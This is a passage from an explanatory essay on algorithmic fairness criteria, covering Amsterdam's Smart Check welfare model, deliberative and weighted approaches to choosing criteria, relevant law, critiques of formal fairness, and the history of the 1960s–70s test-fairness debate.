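*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that such research assumes people are good judges of what is fair. It criticizes Srivastava and colleagues on this point, who call their work descriptive but also say that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's views. The second claim needs a moral argument, because a majority can be wrong about fairness or have a stake in the answer. If most people will never face a bail hearing, they may care more about crime than about needless detention, and counting their votes would give the few who do face one very little say. Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging preferences could push aside the minority who care about fairness measures.

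Surveys are better at showing what worries people and what they would tolerate. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) reports that people were more willing to share data with an audit of a hiring system if the aim was to select the most qualified candidates than if it was to treat groups or similar individuals alike. That finding is useful to an auditor who needs volunteers, whether or not the volunteers are right about fairness.

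Preferences matter more directly if one thinks that a public authority needs the agreement of the people it exercises power over. The authority then has to ask those people, not online workers with nothing at stake, and let them reject the system entirely. Four of Luo and colleagues' 30 participants would not judge the credit model by its outcomes because they thought fairness depended on which information it used. The researchers left them out of the analysis, which was reasonable for their purpose, but a city could not leave out residents who held the same view.

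### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that might contain errors and send them to investigators. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to meetings or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, which analysed the model and reported the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The story also appears as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

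Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. It did not use gender or nationality.

Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so they chose to equalize what they called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. The table compares this with three other measures for the original model.

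| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's criterion) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The city rejected the last measure because it thought that measure captured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

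The city's criterion, equal false positive shares, is easy to confuse with equal false positive rates. A group's false positive share equals its false positive rate multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the base rate, the proportion of the group's applications that deserved investigation. The figures in the table imply that p was about 60 percent for non-Dutch applications and 47 percent for Dutch ones. If Smart Check had met the city's criterion exactly on these data, it would still have flagged non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong about 1.3 times as often as their Dutch counterparts. The difference between the criteria nearly disappears when few applications deserve investigation. With base rates of 5 and 3 percent, the ratio would be 1.02.

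#### The tests and the pilot

The city first tried Smart Check on about a year of recent applications, and investigators checked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch than Dutch applicants, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

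To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that had deserved investigation, and did the reverse among cases that had not. This nearly closed the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap in false positive rates grew between parents and other applicants.

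Lighthouse Reports overstates such trade-offs when it says they are mathematically guaranteed and that reducing one bias always increases another. A more accurate model can sometimes reduce several biases at once.

The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. A more favorable account on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the city could not determine whether it discriminated. The accounts also conflict about whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a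 direct comparison.

Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because a far larger share of the training cases than of real applications deserved investigation. That would explain the extra false alarms but not why they fell more on Dutch applicants.

#### What the welfare recipients' council said

Before these tests, the city had presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after several meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, that the city was processing too much personal data to catch very few people, and that the public had no democratic control over the algorithm. The council estimated that around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.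 The developers removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

The council was not asking for a different fairness criterion, and equalizing false positive rates instead of false positive shares would have met none of its main objections. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have approved, and thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system. That may be true, but they had reason to be wary. An earlier Dutch algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents and led the national government to resign in 2021. Similar distrust seems to exist outside Amsterdam. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which even a right of appeal did little to change benefit recipients' opposition to AI in welfare decisions.

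Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. The city council later agreed. Amsterdam estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

The applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision, with biases of its own. If the city's reason for stopping was discrimination, it had the same reason to change how caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The Participation Council's objections about privacy and proportion, by contrast, were reasons against using Smart Check even if it was no more biased than the caseworkers.

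### Deciding by public reasoning

Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that choosing a criterion is a political task. Any choice favours some people's interests over others', and in a democracy the people whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it. He adapts a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin designed for health care, where no budget can cover every reasonable claim and people disagree about which claims come first. A decision is legitimate, on this view, if it meets four conditions:

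- **Publicity.** The decision-makers publish their choice of criterion and their reasons. Wong adds that they must explain in plain language who is likely to gain and lose.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that people looking for fair terms of cooperation could accept as relevant.
- **Revision and appeal.** People can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
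- **Regulation.** A public body makes sure that organizations, including private companies, meet the other three conditions.

Critics of Daniels and Sabin say the second condition is too vague because it doesn't specify whose judgement of relevance counts. Wong is drawn to a stricter version by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers must choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Then a general gain in efficiency could not override a serious complaint from the people worst affected.

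This differs from a survey because participants have to give reasons and respond to other people's. Wong thinks that adding up votes fails to show respect for the people who lose and teaches nobody anything. Luo and colleagues' sessions lend his view some support, since 10 of the 26 participants changed their priorities as they learned more, which a quick poll would have missed.

Amsterdam met parts of this standard. It released the code, consulted a body that represented recipients, and described the pilot in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. But Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, said the council heard about the project only in the month the pilot was due to start and felt it was being informed rather than asked. More importantly, Wong explicitly sets aside the question of whether an algorithm should be used at all, and that was the question to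 which the Participation Council said no. A city could apply the same four conditions to that question first, but it would then have to be willing to abandon the project.

The procedure may also fail to produce a choice. To apply Badano's test to COMPAS, a court would have to compare the complaint of a Black defendant whom the tool wrongly flagged with that of someone whom a released defendant later assaulted. People who disagree about fairness are likely to disagree about which complaint is stronger. Luo and colleagues note that negotiations among stakeholders can end in deadlock and are hard to run with many people. Wong himself worries that formal deliberation favours people who argue well, and that the search for consensus can silence people who disagree.

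When the procedure works, it establishes that a decision is legitimate, which gives the losers a reason to accept it for now. But they can still believe that the criterion is unfair and campaign to change it, as Wong's third condition assumes some of them will.

### Weighting several criteria

Instead of choosing one criterion, people could compromise by giving each some weight. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, propose a way to do this with eight measures, which come from combining three choices:

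- compare groups, or compare pairs of similar individuals from different groups;
- accept differences in merit or risk between groups as legitimate, or treat them as a result of injustice;
- look at predictions for everyone, or only for people who truly qualify.

Each measure is a ratio, and a value of 1 means equality. Stakeholders negotiate how much weight to give accuracy and each of the measures, and the developers train a model to do as well as possible on the weighted total. Rahman and colleagues hope this will expose conflicts and help people find sensible compromises.

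Suppose someone must choose between two finished tools. Tool X comes close to predictive parity but has very different false positive rates across groups, while tool Y has similar false positive rates but is far from predictive parity.

| | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the groups' predictive values | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Ratio of their false positive rates | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Total if predictive values get 60 percent of the weight | 0.79 | 0.81 |
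| Total if predictive values get 65 percent of the weight | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Suppose a judge wants to give predictive values 90 percent of the weight and a public defender wants to give them 30 percent. The average is 60 percent, so they adopt tool Y. Both might accept this as a reasonable compromise.

But the judge could have won by exaggerating. If she had asked for 100 percent, the average would have been 65 percent and they would have adopted tool X. The defender has the same incentive in the other direction. The result may then depend on who is more willing to exaggerate, which is a poor way to decide what a court owes defendants.

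The choice of weights can also determine the verdict on a single system. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), which examines how well users understand a fairness tool, includes a test question in which the same results on four measures give an overall score of 91 percent under one set of weights and 74 percent under another. Someone who saw only the overall score could easily take it as a measure of the system, without realizing how much it depends on the weights.

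Another objection is that a weighted total lets success on one criterion make up for failure on another. Tool X scores 0.81 even though one group's false positive rate is nearly twice the other's. That is acceptable to someone who thinks the criteria can be traded against each other, but not to someone who thinks no court may jail innocent people in one group at twice the rate of another. Setting a minimum for each ratio before adding them up would respect the second view, as long as some useful tool can meet all the minimums. People would then have to agree on the minimums, which may be as hard as agreeing on a criterion.

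### When the law chooses

Legislatures sometimes take the decision away from designers. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening people with automated hiring tools that have not had a bias audit. The auditor divides the tool's selection rate for each sex and racial group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30 percent of the women and 50 percent of the men, the ratio for women is 0.6. This ratio measures demographic parity. Employers must publish it, but the city sets no minimum, so an employer can comply while using a tool that is far from parity.

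American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a sign that a hiring practice may be discriminatory. An employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which prohibit some practices that disadvantage a group even if nobody intended to discriminate. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring such claims against employers under the Civil Rights Act, but they can expect less help from the government.

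The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for welfare benefits as high-risk. It requires developers of such systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specify a fairness criterion. A city that built another Smart Check would still have to decide for itself whether to equalize false positive shares, false positive rates or something else.

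## Does meeting a criterion make a system fair?

Amsterdam's Participation Council questioned whether the city should use Smart Check at all, and several scholars think the field should have been asking that kind of question. They want to examine two assumptions that people usually make when they argue over whether a court should equalize false positive rates or predictive values. The first is that the court should be allowed to jail people because of a prediction, and the second is that the predicted outcome will be more common in some groups than in others.

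### Green's perfect tool

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) considers a risk tool that never makes a mistake. Perfect prediction is an exception to the impossibility results, so the tool would meet both predictive parity and equalized odds. Using ProPublica's figures for Broward County, it would flag 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants. If judges detained everyone it flagged, Black defendants would be jailed more often because of a higher risk that Green attributes to past and present discrimination, beyond any bias in policing. The court would be adding to an earlier injustice even though every prediction was correct. A supporter of demographic parity would object to the unequal jailing rates, but jailing equal shares of each group would not address the causes of the difference in risk.

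Green calls the usual approach "formal" because it judges a decision only by its inputs and outputs. He argues that the conflict between criteria becomes a troubling dilemma when an oppressed group is more likely to have the trait that counts against people, and an institution then harms those who have it. His "substantive" alternative tries to change these conditions. Its "relational" response reduces the difference between groups before the decision, and its "structural" response reduces what people lose when a decision goes against them. In college admissions, the relational response would make schools more equal, and the structural response would create more ways to live comfortably without a degree.

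Green first asks what causes inequality in pretrial detention, then which reforms would reduce it, and only then whether an algorithm could help.

- **Relational reforms.** Green cites research that wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing reduces crime. He would also decriminalize conduct that legislatures made criminal in order to subjugate minorities.
- **Structural reforms.** Some jurisdictions have stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Others offer high-risk defendants support instead of a cell. Green also cites a 2018 study which found that detention prevents crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect.
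- **Uses for algorithms.** Several states use software to clear old criminal records, and statistical analysis has helped campaigners document how police stop and search minorities. A risk score could also direct help to the people most likely to need it.

Relational reforms weaken the conflict between fairness criteria that the impossibility results describe. If the rate of new arrests among Black defendants in Broward County fell from 51 to 45 percent, a tool with equal predictive values and false negative rates for Black and white defendants would have a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, instead of 1.6 times.

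Structural reforms leave the error rates unchanged but make each error less harmful. In the earlier example of a twelve-month sentence for flagged defendants, people in group A who would not reoffend served 1.8 months more on average than their counterparts in group B. If the sentence were one month, the difference would be about four and a half days.

Green's word "escape" only partly fits these reforms. Better housing may take years to affect crime, and judges have to decide cases in the meantime with current base rates. A support programme with too few places also needs a way to choose among defendants. If it uses an imperfect risk score, the same arithmetic applies to its errors, although failing to offer someone help usually does less harm than jailing them needlessly for a week.

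### One decision-maker in an unjust world

Fazelpour and Lipton's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) connects the problem to an older debate about method. The philosopher John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory works out the principles of a just society, assuming that nearly everyone follows them. Non-ideal theory studies how to act justly when many people don't follow them and past injustice still has effects.

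According to Fazelpour and Lipton, most work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine what a fair system's results would look like, measure how far a real system's results differ, and adjust the system to close the gap. This can fail because the size of a gap does not reveal its cause. Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students at American universities despite past discrimination against them, while Black students are underrepresented partly because of past discrimination against them. Both cases violate demographic parity, but they need different remedies.

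Closing a gap can also hurt people it is meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a computer science admissions model that had to accept men and women at equal rates without using their gender. The model favoured applicants in subfields that many women already choose, such as human-computer interaction. This put women who applied to male-dominated subfields at a disadvantage.

Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility results in the same way. A court that uses a risk tool controls its own predictions, but not who belongs to which group, what has happened to them, or who will offend again. The theorems show that changing the predictions alone cannot produce every equality one might expect in a just world. On this reading, fairness may still be possible, but one decision-maker cannot undo the effects of an unjust society all at once.

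This usefully corrects anyone who concludes from the theorems that every court with a risk tool must act unjustly. But the theorems do not depend on injustice. A just society would still have diseases that are more common in one sex, like the one in Kleinberg and colleagues' example, and the same conflict would arise with an imperfect test for carriers. Unequal base rates are therefore a reason to look for an injustice, but not proof of one.

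The non-ideal reading doesn't settle which inequality the court should accept either. Fazelpour and Lipton acknowledge this and say that the hard part is deciding what to optimize in a given situation. In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren describes six ways to do non-ideal work on fairness. One is to rank the available tools instead of measuring them against an ideal, but Sahlgren notes that even a ranking needs a standard. If one tool has nearly equal predictive values and another has nearly equal false positive rates, the court still has to decide which is less unfair.

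### COMPAS without a racial disparity

Narayanan asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed may fail to respect them as responsible agents who could choose otherwise. Defendants may be unable to understand or challenge their scores, and a risk tool may postpone deeper reform of the courts. These objections do not depend on race, so equal error rates would not resolve them.

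The thought experiment shows that a system without disparities can still be unjust. Disparities may still be harmful, since a tool that wrongly jails people may be worse if most of them belong to one group. Narayanan takes no position on whether risk-based detention is legitimate, and someone who thinks it is could accept the imaginary COMPAS.

Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli explain in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the "category error" in the chapter's title is the mistake of applying a moral category to something it does not fit. In Narayanan's view, fairness belongs to the whole institution that makes a decision, including its staff and appeals process, not to the software alone.

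Legal scholar Megan Stevenson's research in Kentucky supports him. She found that when the state introduced a risk tool for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded by releasing more people, while judges in racially mixed cities changed less. The tool was no more racially biased than the judges had been, and an audit of its scores alone would have missed the difference in how judges responded to it.

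However, studying the institution doesn't settle which comparison matters. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and a city has 500 of each. If the release rate rises by 10 percentage points for everyone in the rural county and by 2 points for everyone in the city, it rises by about 7 points for white defendants overall and 3 points for Black defendants. Two people can agree about everything the judges did, yet the one who compares defendants before the same court will find equal treatment, while the one who compares defendants across the state will find a racial gap.

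#### Why the fairness frame spread

Narayanan spent about five years co-writing a textbook on fairness and calls the experience an "exercise in disillusionment". One of its chapters, *A broader view of discrimination*, already held that few of the necessary interventions are technical fixes. He now tries to explain why so many different people nevertheless made statistical fairness their main concern:

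- Computer scientists got a clean mathematical problem that they could study apart from courts and employers.
- Legal scholars got new puzzles under familiar antidiscrimination law.
- Journalists got stories that readers immediately recognized as wrong. Scholars argued for years about whether unequal error rates matter, but this had little effect on public opinion.
- Civil rights groups and scholars of inequality got fresh attention for old problems, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions.
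- Companies got a demand they could meet with technical adjustments, which threatened them less than calls for wider reform.

Narayanan adds that the frame only seemed to avoid politics. Redistribution divides Americans along party lines, while correcting a biased algorithm sounds like a job for experts who enforce existing law. He calls this "depoliticization" a mirage because someone still has to decide how far to correct the algorithm.

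Narayanan's example is Amazon, which in 2016 used data on costs and efficiency to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a chosen area. Narayanan thinks the policy was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities. But he asks how much of the country's historical inequality a delivery company must repair, and points out that a researcher can devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He would leave the question to democratic politics and have scholars try to change public opinion.

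#### The record of reform

Narayanan judges that the movement has done little to prevent harm, but he names three cases in which treating the problem as discrimination led to some improvement. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, although he also points to a later outside evaluation of the change. Amazon scrapped a résumé-screening program that was biased by gender. British police altered a risk tool after concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods.

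In hiring, by contrast, companies advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts who will do a job well. When journalists tested one system that scores applicants on video, adding a bookshelf to the background raised the score considerably. Such a system could select men and women at equal rates and still waste applicants' and employers' time by failing to predict who will do the job well. Employers use these products mostly for low-paid jobs, so applicants for those jobs bear most of the burden, and no criterion applied to one product at a time can show this.

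This record is an informed judgement, not a count of all the systems researchers have examined. It also leaves out projects that institutions never started because they feared a finding of bias. Narayanan does credit the movement with the public pressure that made the three reforms possible.

### What the criteria are still good for

A court that accepts all these criticisms must still decide whom to release and whom to detain. If it uses a risk score, it needs a threshold, and releasing everyone amounts to setting the threshold above the highest score. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly argue that the most profitable threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society, but that a lender must still set a threshold once someone has decided how to balance the two.

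Statistical comparisons can also stop a system when other objections fail. Amsterdam went ahead with the Smart Check pilot despite the Participation Council's broader objections, but ended it when measurements could not rule out discrimination.

Even evidence against relying on fairness criteria often comes from comparing errors between groups. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from an Ontario college to test six ways of adjusting a system that predicts which students will drop out. They simulated the common situation where a college buys such a system and can change its outputs but not the model. The adjustments shifted disparities without consistently reducing them. Two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged, because they used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The researchers call this "fairness theatre"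 because the official measures can converge while the errors that students experience stay the same or get worse. They detected this by counting, for each group, the struggling students the system missed and the successful students it flagged.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* gives a more principled defence. It argues that fairness criteria test how an institution's failures to achieve a just distribution affect different groups, rather than describing that distribution. Suppose a city wants every eligible household to get a benefit but mistakenly leaves out 100. If 80 of them belong to one of two equally large groups, that group has a complaint even though the city had the same aim for everyone. The paper also warns against treating a satisfied criterion as proof of justice. Fazelpour and Lipton likewise accept that the measures help find disparities worth investigating.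 The critics and defenders therefore disagree more about where reformers should spend their effort than about what a statistic can prove.

### Where the disagreement goes

People who want to look beyond the criteria disagree about what should replace them. *The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) proposes replacing fairness with repair and redress for past harms. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the social conditions that shape people's lives, which would give the field new statistics to dispute. Narayanan would rely on public persuasion, and warns that Americans are unlikely to support much redistribution.

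*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a camera system that detects crimes as they happen with an algorithm that predicts crime from historical patterns. Both may make more errors about minorities, and both operate in an unjust society. The paper finds the predictive algorithm more troubling because its data would not be evidence of anything without that injustice, whereas the camera reports an event. But Green's questions apply to the camera too. His objection holds even for an accurate report if poverty caused the crime and the punishment will deepen that poverty.

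Green concedes that his approach "does not provide an escape from all normative conflict". His first step is to ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes it worse. He observes that supporters of the formal approach tend to answer no, even about pretrial detention. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the answer, but his opponents may also reject his view about who should decide.

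Sometimes the answer to a broader question makes the choice of criterion unnecessary. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. As Narayanan reports, they concluded that even short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. If they are right, courts should not use risk scores to detain anyone, so there would be no false positives to distribute between groups. But this conclusion depends on how people weigh jail against crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel's example set the threshold at a 25 percent risk of violent crime, and a court that accepts that threshold will still detain people and make unequal errors across groups.

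Arguing about policies instead of criteria may also help people agree when their values differ. Narayanan draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials can rarely rank their values in the abstract and often agree on a policy for different reasons. The judge and the public defender who disagreed about their county's risk tool might both support releasing everyone charged with a misdemeanour. The judge could think the risk is too small to justify jail, and the defender could think the county owes something to the neighbourhoods it neglected. If 700 of every 1,000 defendants face only misdemeanour charges, the two would no longer need to agree on a fairness criterion for those 700. They would still need one for the other 300 if the county kept using the tool, and mistakes in either direction do the most harm in those cases.

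## Why has argument not ended the disagreement?

The judge and the public defender still face a choice that predates risk software. Between 1966 and 1976, American researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed criteria closely related to most of those in the COMPAS dispute. They proved that some of these criteria conflict, but never agreed on one. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount this history in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* and ask what computer scientists can learn from it.

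### The testing debate of the 1960s and 1970s

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination by employers above a certain size and by institutions that received federal money, such as universities. People soon asked whether the tests these organizations used were discriminatory. In 1966, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service proposed a statistical way to answer this. Suppose one formula predicts every student's college grades from a test score. Cleary defined the test as biased if the predictions were consistently too high or too low for members of some group. She compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of racial bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

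Other researchers objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still wrongly reject people at different rates in two groups when success was more common in one of them. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed a criterion based on how many people in each group an institution selects, and several other criteria followed.

| Researchers | What must be the same in each group | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
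| Cleary (1966) | The formula that best predicts success from scores | Sufficiency, under some assumptions |
| Thorndike (1971) | People selected, divided by people who would succeed | The ratio that Miconi calculated for COMPAS |
| Cole (1973) | Share selected among people who would succeed | Half of equalized odds |
| Linn (1973) | Share who succeed among people selected | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick (1976) | Share selected among people who would succeed, and share rejected among people who would not | Equalized odds |

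Linn described his criterion without recommending it, and so did Petersen and Novick, who thought equalized odds was impractical, partly because they mistakenly believed it requires equal base rates.

In 1971 Richard Darlington showed why an institution could not, in general, satisfy both Cleary and Thorndike. He restated their criteria as correlations, which measure how closely two quantities go together. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and a correlation of 1 means a perfect one. Let r<sub>GS</sub> be the correlation between group and test score, r<sub>GY</sub> the correlation between group and later success, and r<sub>SY</sub> the correlation between score and success. If the quantities follow a joint normal distribution, Cleary's criterion becomes

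r<sub>GS</sub> = r<sub>GY</sub> / r<sub>SY</sub>

and Thorndike's becomes

r<sub>GS</sub> = r<sub>GY</sub>

Both can hold only if r<sub>GY</sub> = r<sub>GY</sub> / r<sub>SY</sub>, which means that either r<sub>GY</sub> is 0, so success is unrelated to group, or r<sub>SY</sub> is 1, so the test predicts success perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues found essentially the same two exceptions 45 years later.

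Darlington also considered a criterion related to separation, r<sub>GS</sub> = r<sub>GY</sub> × r<sub>SY</sub>, and one related to demographic parity, r<sub>GS</sub> = 0. Suppose the correlation is 0.2 between group and success and 0.5 between score and success. The correlation between group and score should then be 0.4 under Cleary's criterion, 0.2 under Thorndike's, 0.1 under the one related to separation and 0 under the one related to demographic parity. Thorndike's figure is the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.1, so one could adopt it as a compromise. Darlington doubted that his colleagues would, since they were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise".

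In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject. Research on statistical definitions of test fairness then seems to have stopped almost at once. Hutchinson and Mitchell give several reasons:

- The researchers had many definitions but no clear way to tell when to prefer one.
- Some of them decided that the definitions distracted from a more basic problem, which was how to justify compensating disadvantaged people.
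- Linn and others pointed out that each definition contained value judgements, which statistics could not supply.
- Test designers had a more manageable task available. They could look for individual questions that people of equal ability in different groups answered correctly at different rates, using the rest of the test as the measure of ability.

Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that the work died out as researchers tried to identify fairness unambiguously and lost touch with the needs of law and politics. They reconstructed this from what the researchers published, and it is hard to say which reason mattered most. Looking back in 2001, Cole and a co-author called the results "ultimately disappointing".

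The wider dispute continued without the researchers. In 1981 the United States Employment Service began to rank each test-taker only against people of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. It became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991. The ban settled what the service could do with the scores, but it gave people who thought race-norming was fair no new reason to change their minds.

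Much the same argument arose earlier over paper tests, so something more general than software must keep the disagreement going. The secrecy of COMPAS's code and the incentives that Narayanan describes among computer scientists and journalists may still have shaped the recent debate.

### One word with several meanings

Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, attribute part of the disagreement to vocabulary. People from different disciplines use "fairness" to mean different things, and when they encounter another meaning they often insist more firmly on their own discipline's approach. In European Union law, for example, fairness is both a principle for processing personal data and a standard for how businesses may influence consumers (*Research agenda for algorithmic fairness studies*), and neither is a comparison of false positive rates. *Fairness and Artificial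 Intelligence* (2025) discusses a procedural sense of fairness, which requires officials to apply a rule consistently. An automated system that gives every speeding driver the same fine meets this requirement, even if one driver was rushing to see a sick relative in hospital.

Technical terms cause confusion too. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, Kong (2025) treats "predictive parity" and "calibration" as two names for one criterion, although flags based on a calibrated score can be right more often in one group than in another. A reader who learned the terms from Kong could misunderstand Chouldechova's theorem.

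Better definitions would not be enough to end the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. Even if neither could use the words "fair" or "biased", they would still disagree about what a court should do. ProPublica could say that a court should not rely on a tool that, among defendants who stay out of trouble, wrongly flags 45 percent of those who are Black and 23 percent of those who are white. Northpointe could accept both figures and still say that the court should rely on the tool.

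Mulligan and colleagues make the more modest claim that the bitter debates about COMPAS arose partly because it was unclear how people were assessing fairness. That is plausible for people who joined the argument later and did not realize that the two sides were dividing the same errors by different totals, but less so for ProPublica and Northpointe, who soon understood each other's calculations. Mulligan and colleagues offer a set of questions to help people find out where they disagree. They do not try to pick the proper meaning of fairness, and hope that people can work together without a consensus once they understand their differences.

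### Disputes about facts

People can also disagree about fairness because they disagree about the facts. The standard example is the use of arrests to measure crime. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups commit a crime, but the police arrest 75 percent of the offenders in group A and 50 percent in group B. The records then show base rates of 30 and 20 percent. A score calibrated for arrest will average 0.3 in group A and 0.2 in group B, although members of both groups are equally likely to offend.

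If everyone learned that this was the case, much of their disagreement could disappear. A defender of calibration would have to admit that the score overstated the risk of crime in group A relative to group B. The two groups' true base rates would be equal, so the impossibility results would no longer prevent a tool that predicted crime itself from meeting both predictive parity and equalized odds. Surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered or committed can provide evidence, though they have errors too.

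Scholars are still debating why some groups have higher recorded rates of reoffending than others, according to *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, which uses conviction records from England and Wales. Friedler and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what they assume about the relationship between the data and what they really care about. In 1971, Thorndike similarly criticized earlier work for assuming that the measure of success, such as college grades, was unbiased.

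But the facts settle the matter only if they show that the base rates for crime are equal. If 450 people in group A and 350 in group B commit crimes, the base rates still differ. A tool with equal predictive values and equal false negative rates would then have a false positive rate about 1.5 times as high in group A, and its users would again have to choose. ProPublica and Northpointe also used the same arrest records, so their disagreement cannot have been mainly about how well arrests measure crime.

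The testing debate is further evidence that facts alone do not settle disagreements about fairness. Cleary found little bias in tests, but the campaign against them continued. In 1969 the Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests because institutions used them to deny Black people economic opportunities. A test can have that effect even if it predicts grades equally well for everyone.

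A court can sometimes avoid the question of fairness by deciding a case on a fact. In 1964 an official in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, with a five-minute screening test that took no account of the disadvantages some groups faced. The Illinois Supreme Court found that Myart had passed the test, so it did not rule on whether the test was fair.

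### Is fairness an essentially contested concept?

Some scholars think that disagreement is part of what fairness is like. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* calls fairness and justice essentially contested concepts, a term that the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956. He meant concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly, but with genuine arguments and not just through confusion. His examples included art, democracy and social justice. He set out seven conditions, which in simplified form are:

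- The concept is a term of praise, as when someone calls a decision fair.
- What it praises is complex. A fair decision may have to be accurate, consistent and considerate of the people it burdens.
- People can describe it in different ways by giving its parts different importance.
- New circumstances can change how people use it, and nobody can predict those changes in advance.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use, and defends its own use against theirs.
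- All sides trace their use back to an exemplar, an original example or tradition whose authority they accept.
- Competition between the uses plausibly helps to preserve or improve on what the exemplar achieved.

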